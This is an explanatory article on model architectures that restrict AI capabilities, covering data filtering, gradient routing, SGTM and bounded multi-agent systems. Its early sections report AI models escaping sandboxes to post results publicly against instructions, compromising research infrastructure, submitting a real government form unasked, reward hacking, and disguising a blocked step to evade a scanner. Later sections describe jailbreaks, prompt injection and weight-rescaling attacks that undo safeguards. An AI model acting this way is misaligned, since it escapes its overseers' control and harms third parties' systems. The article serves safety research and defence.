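# Model architectures that restrict what an AI system can do outside its task

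## What it means to build a limit into a model

Architectural limits on AI are restrictions built into the structure of a model, or into the software around it, that make certain actions impossible or at least much harder. The more common safeguard is to train a general-purpose model to behave in certain ways, such as declining to explain how to make a nerve agent, but the model still contains that knowledge. Architectural limits include networks with removable parts, programs that block forbidden actions before the system takes them, and input channels that mark text as data. All of them aim to prevent *out-of-scope actions*, which are actions that fall outside the system's task or its user's permission.

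OpenAI disclosed two such cases in the summer of 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was told to post the results of an internal test only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (an isolated environment that blocks outside access), then published the results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes cybersecurity evaluations that July in which several models running under reduced safeguards got past the controls that kept them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

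### Ability, inclination and permission

A limit can restrict what a model is able, inclined, or permitted to do.

A model's *capability* is its ability to perform a kind of task, whether or not it ever does so. One way to limit capability is to build a narrower system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 participants, gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold is highly skilled in one domain but is neither autonomous nor general, which makes it easy to control.

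Inclination is how often, and in what circumstances, a model uses an ability it has. Song and colleagues call this propensity and treat it separately in risk assessment, because a system may be able to undermine human control but seldom do so, or may have limited skills and use them whenever it can.

Permissions are set outside the model. They specify which files, passwords, tools and network connections it may use for a task. A permission can be written in the model's instructions or enforced by other software. A written instruction is weaker because it works only if the model follows it. Paul Cragg, chief technology officer of the security firm NormCyber, said in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that an AI system "doesn't reliably understand the boundaries a human employee would take for granted".

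Skill, inclination and permission all mattered in the GitHub case. Earlier OpenAI models gave up on the upload when they faced the same sandbox. The newer model was skilled enough to find the weakness and persistent enough to keep looking for it. Its permissions were limited by an instruction it disregarded and a flawed sandbox. Without the skill, the persistence or the flaw, the results would not have reached GitHub. The fixes OpenAI listed addressed inclination and permission but did not remove the skill. OpenAI trained the model to keep track of its instructions over long runs and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session.

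### The parts of a language model

Taking a skill away is hard because of how a neural network stores what it has learned. A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of *transformer blocks*, often several dozen, and the model uses the last block's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. How the blocks change the vectors depends on the model's parameters, or *weights*, which are billions of numbers set during training and normally fixed afterwards.

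Each transformer block has two main parts. The first, *attention*, scores each earlier token for relevance to the current one and mixes in information in proportion to the scores, so the vector for "it" can take in information about the noun it stands for. The second, the *feed-forward layer* or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a large table of weights, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second table. Both parts add their results to the vector rather than replacing it, so the rest of the network still runs if a component contributes zero. This makes it practical to switch off or delete a component so that it adds nothing to the output, which is called *ablation*.

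Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the next token in some text. The *gradient* gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and a *gradient update* moves all the weights a small step the other way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

In an ordinary model, every piece of text can change every weight. Knowledge of virology is therefore spread through the same weights that hold grammar and cookery, and nobody can identify the virology weights and delete them. A *module* is a set of weights reserved for one domain or function, which an operator can switch on or off as a unit. Ordinary training does not produce such modules by itself.

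*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It uses the same gradient updates as the original training but needs far fewer computing resources. A *LoRA adapter* (low-rank adaptation) reduces those needs further. The trainer freezes a weight table W and trains a correction made of two thin tables, B and A, so that the layer computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536, or 0.4 per cent of that. The adapter is a separate file that an operator can attach or detach, so it is well suited to serve as a switchable module. It also reduces the computing resources needed to retrain a model to undo a safeguard.

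A *mixture-of-experts model* replaces a single feed-forward layer with several parallel ones, called *experts*. For each token, a small network called the *router* scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores. This lets the model have a very large number of weights while using only a fraction of them for each token. The usual method trains the router for good predictions and an even workload, and nothing in it ties an expert to a subject that a person would name. Although experts look like ready-made modules, deleting one would therefore not remove a subject such as chemistry from what the model knows.

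### Why refusals and filters leave the ability in place

Refusal training is a form of fine-tuning in which trainers present harmful requests with a refusal as the right answer, and each update makes a refusal more probable after similar prompts. The loss is already low once the reply opens with an apology, so training puts no pressure on the model to lose the knowledge behind the withheld answer. It even puts some pressure on the model to keep that knowledge, since the chemistry behind a harmful answer also helps answer thousands of permitted questions. Refusal training instead changes the path from question to answer. A prompt that the training did not anticipate can reopen that path (a *jailbreak*), and Song and colleagues, writing in May 2025, noted that such attacks still routinely succeeded. Retraining can reopen it too. They reported that even the best methods for making safeguards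 withstand retraining often failed after a few dozen steps of fine-tuning on harmful data.

An output filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that reads a reply before the user sees it and blocks what it classifies as dangerous. It does not change the model's weights. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the filter can be a real obstacle because the user cannot remove it. Song and colleagues distinguish an AI *model* from an AI *system*, which is the model together with its filters, interface and other components. A limit that is part of the system, such as an output filter, no longer applies when someone runs the model outside that system.

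In *post-hoc unlearning*, the developer changes a trained model's weights to suppress knowledge it already holds, for example by training it to give useless answers about dangerous viruses while keeping its other answers intact. It is hard to tell whether this removes the knowledge or only suppresses it, because a model that has lost the knowledge and one that merely fails to express it get the same low score on a virology quiz.

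A *recovery test* can distinguish a model that has lost a capability from one that still retains part of it. The tester fine-tunes the restricted model on a fixed sample of the removed domain and measures how much of the capability returns. The best comparison is a model that never saw the domain in training, which *data filtering* produces by removing the relevant texts beforehand. If the restricted model learns much faster than this baseline from the same sample, it had retained something from the domain. Enough data and computing time will teach virology to almost any large model, so the test can estimate how much of each an attacker would need but cannot prove that the capability was absent. A result is therefore hard to interpret without the sample size and the number of training steps.

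Removing a capability also requires defining where it begins and ends. Song and colleagues point out that some laboratory protocols are used in both harmless and harmful experiments. A person can also split a harmful task into steps that are each harmless. A limit broad enough to cover all of these cases removes useful knowledge too.

### Against whom a limit has to hold

The most familiar source of out-of-scope action is a user without permission, such as a member of the public who wants a dangerous recipe or an employee who asks for records above their clearance. This user can rephrase requests, lie about who they are and try repeatedly, but they work through the ordinary interface and cannot access the weights, so refusals, filters and access checks all offer some protection.

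Most of these protections fail against someone who has the weights and can retrain them. The developer may have released the weights, as with open-weight models, or a thief may have copied them. Either way, the new holder can run the model without filters or monitors and fine-tune away its refusals. Switching off a module doesn't help if its parameters are included with the rest. The capability has to be missing from the weights the person holds, and the recovery test provides evidence of whether it is.

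Hostile text in the input is a danger even when the user is honest and the weights are safe. *Prompt injection* is text in a document, web page or tool result that an AI system wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, an assistant that summarises email might read a message with an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Language models are vulnerable because they receive the user's order and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in the standard architecture marks which tokens the model should obey. Text that isn't hostile can cause the same problem. In the GitHub case, the public benchmark included instructions for participants to submit results on GitHub, and the model followed those instead of the order to use only Slack.

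The remaining source is the model's own goals. This covers both aims that nobody gave the model and the pursuit of an assigned aim by means that nobody allowed. Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control* describes a test at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which an unreleased model had to fill in a practice version of a government form. When the practice version was unavailable, the model went to the real website and submitted the real form. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI identified a more troubling mixture of reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend), persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication between agents, and agents adopting goals from one another. The last of these overlaps with prompt injection, since a message from another agent is also text that arrives in the input.

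When unwanted behaviour comes from the model itself, a limit has to withstand the model's attempts to get around it. OpenAI reports that when a scanner blocked one step of a long task, a model disguised the step so that the scanner no longer recognised it. Checks on single actions are weak against such behaviour because each action can look acceptable even when the whole sequence leads to a result that nobody would have approved.

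### Least privilege

The principle of *least privilege* is an old computer security rule for programs whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated it in 1975, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, to limit the damage from an accident or error. The principle suits AI agents well because it makes no assumption about intentions, and an agent's inclinations are the hardest thing about it to verify.

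On 15 October 2026, India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, issued an advisory about AI agents that had reached live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluations. *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* (The Indian Express) reports that the agents got in through passwords and settings exposed in application configurations and public code repositories, and through cloud accounts with excessive permissions. None of the affected organisations had noticed the intrusions. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) asks organisations to define explicit limits on what agents may plan and execute on their own, and to keep a means of interrupting them.

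Those measures restrict access. The more ambitious idea is to apply least privilege to capabilities as well, so that a model that answers questions about invoices has no knowledge of virology for anyone to misuse. Each configuration of a model would then have a *capability profile*, the set of capabilities it is meant to have. An administrator can list access rights and revoke them one by one, but can't do this with a capability spread over billions of shared weights. Designers have to either confine the capability to its own part of the model, so that it can be removed, or keep it out of the model from the start.

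Song and colleagues name "de-generalised (domain-scoped) systems" as a research direction for avoiding hazardous capabilities, and they say there is limited empirical research on how controllable modular systems are. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a poll of 53 specialists, has no entry for such architectures as a group. The closest entry, "limiting models' ability to perform harmful tasks", ranked 62nd of 76 areas, scoring 3.6 out of 5 for importance and 2.8 for tractability from only five raters. "Building verifiable and robust AI architectures" ranked 45th, and its twelve raters disagreed more than those of any other area.

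## Narrow models: leaving out what the task does not need

The simplest way to keep a capability out of a model is never to train the model on it. A company that wants a coding assistant could train a small network on code alone, but few developers build language models this way. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe that the best systems at mathematics and coding can also answer questions about Roman history and cookery, and that developers who need a specialist model usually fine-tune a general one. They tested whether a network can learn a narrow skill when trained on that skill alone, and whether someone can extract the skill from a general network that is already trained.

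### Skills that depend on other skills

The first experiments used an artificial task in which the researchers controlled how one skill depends on another. The task is to compute parity, which is 1 if a group of bits (zeros and ones) contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Each input has four control bits followed by 64 task bits, and each control bit has its own fixed set of four task bits. When one control bit is on, the answer is the parity of its four task bits, and when all four are on, the answer is the parity of all sixteen task bits in their sets.

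Parity is hard to learn from examples because partial knowledge earns nothing. A network that has found fifteen of the sixteen relevant bits still does no better than a coin toss. There is an easier route, however. If p₁ to p₄ are the parities of the four small sets, the answer to the large problem is

y = p₁ ⊕ p₂ ⊕ p₃ ⊕ p₄

where ⊕ gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. A network that already computes the four small parities only has to combine four bits.

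Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the four simple tasks and the sixteen-bit task together, and 27 of them learned the sixteen-bit task within two billion examples, most in fewer than 200 million. Another 40 networks trained on the sixteen-bit task alone, and none learned it within the same limit. Depth also helped. With one hidden layer instead of two, 19 of 40 networks succeeded, and they took longer. This fits the explanation that the first layer computes the small parities and the second combines them.

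The authors call the task fairly contrived and do not know how often real skills behave like this. They note that self-driving cars do not need to train on a broad corpus of text. But the experiment shows how a narrow training set can fail. A developer who limits the data to the task may also leave out simpler skills that the task builds on, and the task description may not reveal which ones.

### Why skills do not come apart cleanly

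The alternative is to train on everything and remove the surplus later. *Pruning* does this by deleting neurons, the individual units of a network's layers. For each neuron g, the researchers measured how much the average loss L on the wanted task changed when they switched it off:

s(g) = | L(with g) − L(without g) |

They then deleted neurons in order of score, lowest first. If each skill had its own neurons, this would keep the wanted skill and remove the others.

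Researchers tested pruning on networks that had learned two unrelated families of parity tasks, trying to keep a skill from one family and remove its counterpart in the other. They pruned as much as they could while still being able to restore the wanted skill with a little retraining. Retraining could then often bring back part of the unwanted skill too. Some neurons contributed to both families, and the amount of overlap varied with the random starting weights, so a developer could not count on separating the skills cleanly.

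A penalty during extra training solved the problem in these small networks. The researchers continued training on the wanted task while minimising

L(θ) + λ Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θᵢ²)

The second term adds up the size of each neuron's weights, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. The penalty pushes a neuron's weights towards zero as a group unless the wanted task needs them. After this treatment, the researchers could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. Gradient routing, by contrast, is meant to prevent the overlap from forming during the original training.

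They also compared pruning with training a small specialist network from scratch and with *distillation*, in which a small network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one. In one test, the network had to recognise only the even digits in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten numerals, with at least 97 per cent accuracy. Pruning a large network achieved this with fewer neurons and fewer examples than either alternative. Aggressive pruning could reach it reliably with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, which neither alternative could do.

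For language models, the narrow task was to predict the text of Python files. The researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters, and retrained the smaller model on Python. For a given final size and amount of data, pruning and retraining worked better than either training from scratch or distilling from an eight-billion-parameter model. The comparison assumes that the general model has already been trained.

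Given enough retraining, deleting components at random worked about as well as deleting the ones scored least important, which makes it doubtful that pruning selected the Python knowledge. In one comparison, the randomly pruned model reached a loss of 1.301 after 5,365 steps, compared with about 1.3 for the original model. If there is a separate set of Python neurons, the scoring method did not find it. The researchers also tested the pruned language models only on Python, so the experiment does not show that those models lost knowledge of any other subject.

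Michaud and colleagues leave open whether a general model's ability comes from many task-specific circuits or from a single unified algorithm. If it comes from many circuits, moving the right ones into a smaller network should produce a competent narrow model. If it comes from a single algorithm, a narrow system as strong as a general one may be much harder to build.

### Deep Ignorance: leaving out one subject

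Data filtering has the more modest aim of leaving one hazardous subject out of a general model's training, so the model still learns most of the simpler skills that other tasks depend on. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, using different filters to remove text related to biological weapons.

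The filter had two stages. The first searched every document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from relevant papers, and flagged any document with two or more of them. The second was a small classifier that judged the flagged document as a whole. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, which was 8.42 per cent of the main training set. The "weak" filter did the same for the main set but used the classifier in the final training phase, where it discarded about 5 per cent of documents instead of 9. Even running both stages on all the data added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

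The term list caught about 98 per cent of the relevant documents in tests. Between 42 and 56 per cent of what it flagged was harmless, so the strong filter also removed a lot of ordinary science.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. A model could score 46 per cent without knowing any of these facts, by always picking the longest answer. They therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side and each answer gets its own probability score. Random guessing gives about 25 per cent on both versions.

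| Training data | Biothreat facts, multiple choice | Biothreat facts, answers scored separately | General knowledge, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

General ability hardly declined. The strongly filtered model dropped to chance on the harder version but stayed ten points above chance on the multiple-choice version, so either some knowledge got through the filter or the questions still contained clues to the answers.

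The researchers then simulated an attacker who has the weights by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens from 24,453 biothreat-related papers. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by the best post-training methods. One of those methods was *circuit breaking*, which trains adapters to scramble a model's internal vectors when it processes hazardous text. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but the filtered models' scores did not change.

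Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and the researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. An attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand more. The researchers expect good training text to be scarcer than computing power, because making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. If so, filtering hinders a thief who has only the weights more than one who also has a collection of specialist texts.

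### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well because they could still draw answers from a scientific text, even though they had never learned the facts. Circuit breaking interfered with this, and models with both protections failed on many questions even though the prompt contained the answer. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together.

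The paper responds that a person who can search for the right passage could read it without the model. That is fair for its test, because the questions were designed to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract. The argument is less reassuring for work that draws on dozens of papers, which the test did not cover, because the model may help most there by combining them. An agent with web access can also fetch the papers itself, so a filtered model needs limits on its tools too.

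A company that keeps its weights private could make use of the same weakness by training one filtered model and connecting it to a database of sensitive literature only when a trusted user is logged in.

Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on habits. In other studies, models trained on data with toxic text removed were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to go along with harmful requests don't require precise knowledge. If they are right, filtering would have done little to curb the persistence of the OpenAI model that published its results on GitHub.

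### Finer filters, and a challenge

A document filter keeps or discards a whole text, even a travel article with only one paragraph about malaria. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show dangerous skills, so they used medicine as a stand-in. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the training program replaced each one with a placeholder and left it out of the loss.

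Filtering medical content out of the training data became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as a model trained with token filtering, and about 1/30 to match one trained with document filtering. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology, and no worse in other subjects.

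Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning results are less favourable to document filtering than those in *Deep Ignorance*. To regain the unfiltered model's performance on medical text, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, a leading unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering as after RMU. The two studies used different subjects, model sizes and unlearning methods, so the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance* may not carry over to other settings. Rathi and Radford add that the trend with model size could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that filtering misses, or from a search tool.

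Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question whether missing knowledge is what slowed the attacks. Attention scores a pair of tokens by multiplying two vectors, a query and a key, and a separate table of weights produces each. If an attacker multiplies the query table by 8 and divides the key table by 8, the product and the model's answers stay the same, but fine-tuning has a different effect. Measured on the original scale, a step of plain gradient descent now moves the key table 64 times as far and the query table one 64th as far. This rescaling takes one pass over the weights and needs no data.

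Rosati and colleagues tried the rescaling on the published *Deep Ignorance* models, fine-tuning them for 293 steps on questions from the biothreat test. The strongly filtered model scored 58.5 per cent on its training questions without rescaling and 69.3 per cent with it, about the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9. They conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance once an attacker can choose the scale. Their results on questions held back from training support a weaker conclusion. On those questions, rescaling raised the filtered model's score from 45.3 to 54.0 per cent, while the unfiltered model scored 60.0. It therefore closed more than half of the gap, in three short runs per model. Rescaling takes little effort and was not part of the original attacks, and a recovery test that omits it can overstate how well a model resists.

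### A yardstick that costs one training run per profile

Despite these doubts, researchers usually judge whether a module can really be removed by comparing the model with one trained on filtered data. A model trained without virology papers has no suppressed virology for an attacker to uncover, apart from what the filter missed. Methods that work on a finished model offer no such assurance, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) raises the possibility that they face fundamental limits in removing some kinds of knowledge. If a model with a module switched off relearns a subject no faster than a filtered model does in a recovery test, the module probably held nearly everything the model knew about that subject.

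A model can be made more resistant to relearning a subject than filtering alone makes it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the main training data and interleaved ordinary training with gradient ascent, which reverses the usual update to make the model worse at the unwanted subject. At one billion parameters, the resulting model needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text from an attacker to reach an unfiltered model's performance as a model that had only been filtered. Stronger suppression made the model somewhat worse at predicting the text it was meant to handle.

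The main drawback of filtering is that a developer has to choose the capability profile before training starts. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call separately trained models a gold standard for controlling access, but each profile needs its own training run and its own deployed model. If an administrator can grant or withhold access to each of four subjects independently, there are 16 possible profiles. One *Deep Ignorance* model took about 15,600 processor-hours to train, so 16 would take about 250,000, even though these models are small by current standards. Modular designs such as GRAM are meant to provide every profile from a single training run.

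A developer can save some of this by training one filtered base model and then training copies of it on the restricted subjects. Rathi and Radford think this would be reasonably efficient for the developer and still quite expensive for an attacker. But Roland and colleagues point out that the developer must still run a separate copy for each profile, even one that few people use.

### Systems of small, bounded agents

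A developer could divide the work among several narrow models instead of using one model per profile. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue for systems of specialised agents, each with deliberate limits on what it can know and do. Their example of an agent that is narrow but not weak is a calculator, which is nearly perfect at arithmetic but useless for proving a theorem. A planner, a coder and a document searcher could together complete a job that none of them could do alone.

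The safety argument is that people can inspect and control the connections between agents more easily than the inside of one large model. Each agent has a defined set of inputs, tools and permissions, and a log of what it passes on, so an operator can trace a failure to one component and replace it. Hyland and colleagues give the example of a company assistant in which no single agent has access to private data, untrusted web pages and unrestricted outside communication at once. An agent that reads a hostile web page then has no private data to send.

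Proponents of replacing a general agent with coordinated narrow agents present this as a position to investigate and accept that it has drawbacks. Such a system has less general capability for the same computing power, and a single agent may do better at work that depends on one long chain of reasoning. The narrow agents may also collude. The coordinator is a particular difficulty, because if dividing up the work takes a highly capable model with access to everything, the system again contains the general agent it was meant to replace. Proponents suggest using coordinators with narrow mandates, having several independent coordinators check each other, and leaving decisions to humans where safety is at stake.

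Restricting each model separately does not guarantee that a combination of models is safe. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that an attacker can split a harmful project into pieces and give each piece to the model best suited to it. A strong model with safeguards solves the difficult but harmless parts, and a weaker model without safeguards does the easy malicious ones. In the paper's experiments, combinations of models produced hacking scripts and manipulative tweets far more often than either model did alone.

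The strong model in such a scheme never receives a request that it ought to refuse. If the attacker uses models from different companies, no single company sees the whole project. Within a single system, a monitor could look for the pattern, but it would need access to every subtask and enough knowledge to recognize what they accomplish together. The design tries to keep any one agent from having such broad access and knowledge.

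## Gradient routing: confining a skill to parameters that can be removed

Data filtering is limited by the accuracy of the labels used to choose what to leave out, and it needs a new training run for every capability profile. Gradient routing keeps the unwanted text in the training data but controls which weights learn from it, so that the developer can delete those weights afterwards. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024). In a talk of the same name, co-author Alex Turner explained that training a model against a capability can teach it to keep the capability and hide it in the situations the training covers. The researchers therefore let the model learn the skill and try to control where in the network this happens.

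### Choosing which weights each example may change

Gradient routing changes only the step in which the network learns from its error. The developer divides the weights into blocks and gives every training example a label. A *mask*, m, then sets how strongly an example with that label may change each block b:

θ_b ← θ_b − η · m_b(label) · ∇L

A mask of 1 gives a block the ordinary update, and a mask of 0 leaves it unchanged. Both blocks still help produce the answer.

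A toy model that adds the outputs of two blocks shows the effect. The developer will keep block A and delete block B. Each block has one weight for general text and one for virology text. All four weights start at zero, the correct output is always 1, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate η is 0.5.

In ordinary training, the first virology example produces an output of 0, so the gradient on each block's virology weight is −1. Both weights move to 0.5 and together give the right answer. General text has the same effect on the other two weights. Deleting block B then halves the output on both subjects, which damages the wanted skill as much as the unwanted one.

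Now suppose virology examples have a mask of 0 for A and 1 for B, and general examples have the reverse. Three virology examples move B's virology weight to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, while A's stays at zero. Three general examples do the same for A's general weight. When the developer deletes B, the output is still 0.875 on general text but 0 on virology. A real network has no weights set aside for virology in advance, and most of its weights are used for many subjects, so the separation is never this complete.

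Cloud and colleagues applied their masks to the outputs of chosen neurons rather than directly to the weights. If h is a neuron's output, the program replaces it with

m · h + (1 − m) · stop(h)

where "stop" passes a value forward but blocks the gradient on the way back. The sum always equals h, so the prediction doesn't change. With m at 0, however, the example can no longer change the weights that produced h. Fractional masks weaken the update, and negative masks reverse it, which makes those weights worse at the example.

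### From handwritten digits to virology

The researchers first tested gradient routing on a small network that compressed each image of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and then rebuilt the image from them. Training routed the digits 0 to 4 to the top sixteen numbers and 5 to 9 to the bottom sixteen. To check the split, they trained a separate decoder to rebuild every digit from the bottom sixteen numbers alone. Its average error per pixel was 0.08 on the digits 5 to 9 and 0.32 on the digits 0 to 4, for which it produced nearly the same blur every time.

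One of the comparisons shows a weakness of data filtering. A network trained only on the digits 5 to 9, without routing, encoded the digits 0 to 4 just as well, with an error of 0.08 on both groups, probably because all digits consist of similar strokes. But routing alone could not separate the digits either. It also needed a penalty that pushed the 32 numbers towards zero, and Cloud and colleagues call this particular separation "unnatural" for the network.

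Routing a few words in language models also affected related words. The researchers trained a 303-million-parameter model and routed the token "California" to a single position in the vectors passed between its middle layers. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that position included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. Adding a number at that position made the model write about California.

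The researchers used a procedure called *Expand, Route, Ablate* to remove knowledge from a model with 28 million parameters. The model was trained on 400,000 simple children's stories, and they wanted to remove its knowledge of those that mention trees, forests or woodland, about a fifth of the total. They added 64 neurons to each of the first five feed-forward layers. In the forest stories, they routed each word's training updates to these neurons according to how typical the word was of such stories: "tree" strongly, "bird" partly and "the" hardly at all. They then deleted the new neurons and repaired the damage with a little training on 64 ordinary stories.

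Expand, Route, Ablate did best when some forest stories had no label. Filtering leaves those stories in the training data, and the model learns from them. At every proportion of missing labels the researchers tried, Expand, Route, Ablate removed more of the model's skill with forest stories than filtering did, and more of that loss remained after retraining on 64 forest stories. With perfect labels, filtering held up best after retraining. Expand, Route, Ablate matched but did not beat the unlearning method RMU after the researchers corrected for the general damage it did.

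The sample stories show that damage. Given an opening about a big oak tree, a model trained on filtered data wrote fluently but turned the tree into a character named Bob. The routed model still wrote about squirrels and branches, but in broken sentences, and it also made mistakes when the prompt was about a kind girl and didn't mention trees. These few samples look more like a loss of fluency than a loss limited to the subject of trees.

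The largest test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. The researchers routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts from the WMDP collection and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text, so at first the deletion hurt general ability more than biology. After 32 steps of repair training on ordinary text and 20 steps of retraining on two of the biology texts, the loss was still 0.182 above its original level on biology but only 0.032 above it on ordinary text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the measurement lowered the biology figure only to 0.171, so the effect went beyond those words. This is good evidence that virology had become concentrated in the deleted neurons. It is little evidence of how the method would fare against a determined attacker, who would have far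 more than two texts for retraining.

### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a variant called *Selective Gradient Masking* (SGTM) to reduce the general damage. In the original method, masking a neuron's output also blocks the learning signal that passes through that neuron to all earlier layers, so those layers learn from a distorted signal. Even with the mask, unwanted text can still change the feed-forward layer's second table of weights.

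SGTM computes every gradient normally, then sets the gradients of the protected weights to zero just before the update. It does this in every transformer block, reserving a few feed-forward neurons and an attention head (one of the parallel units in the attention layer) in each block for the unwanted subject. It also switches off these reserved weights for some of the general text, to train the model to work without them.

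| Training text | Weights that take part in the prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | All | Reserved only |
| Confidently labelled as general | All except the reserved ones | Protected only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | All | Both |

To test the effect of wrong labels, Shilov and colleagues trained models of up to 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish, deliberately leaving a share of the Spanish stories unlabelled. With filtering, the model's Spanish improved quickly once even a few stories got past the filter. SGTM was much less sensitive to the missing labels and also beat the original gradient routing in both languages. Its English was slightly worse than with filtering. When 1 per cent of the Spanish was unlabelled, SGTM's English was about as good as that of a filtered model after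 80 per cent of its training.

*Leakage* is Shilov and colleagues' term for the share of unlabelled material that the protected weights effectively learn. In one run, training included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the researchers deleted the reserved weights, the model's Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore about 0.7 per cent. With filtering it is 100 per cent by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but all of these models are tiny, and the trend may not continue in larger ones.

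The researchers also varied how often English stories were mislabeled as Spanish. For most combinations of error rates, SGTM removed more of the model's Spanish than filtering did, but kept somewhat less of its English. Filtering could remove as much Spanish as SGTM only if the classifier caught every Spanish story.

### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues use *absorption* to mean the tendency of unlabelled examples to update the region that already specialises in their subject. They suggest that routing a few labelled examples creates useful features in that region. Those features then help predict related unlabelled text, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

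In the toy model, suppose that B's virology weight has reached 0.875 when an unlabelled virology example arrives, and both blocks are allowed to learn from it. The output is 0.875, so the error is 0.125, and A's virology weight moves from 0 to 0.0625. If B's weight had been 0, A's weight would have moved to 0.5.

Absorption happens only if the reserved region takes part in the prediction. DEMix, an earlier design that gives each subject its own expert, sends unlabelled forest stories through the general expert alone. The forest expert can't reduce the error on those stories, so the general expert learns the subject in full. In the experiment with the children's stories, deleting DEMix's forest expert removed the subject only when every forest story had a label.

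Shilov and colleagues tested directly whether a region that has specialised in a subject attracts further learning about it. They took a bilingual model trained with perfect labels, showed it new stories without any masks, and measured the size of the gradients relative to the weights. Spanish stories produced much larger relative gradients in the reserved weights than in the protected ones, and English stories did the opposite, so each region did attract further learning about its own subject.

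The evidence is weaker for the protected weights. These weights received gradients from Spanish that were only slightly smaller than those from English, even though leakage was very low. The researchers suspect the direction of the updates matters as well as their size, but leave this for future work. The measurement also comes from a finished model with perfect labels, so it doesn't show how the specialisation forms when many labels are missing.

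### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

In the most realistic test of SGTM, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They aimed to remove the model's knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the text. Wikipedia's topic classifier gave each article one label, so an article labelled as medicine could still contain a good deal of biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which left only the biology articles out of the training data, and a strict filter, which also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

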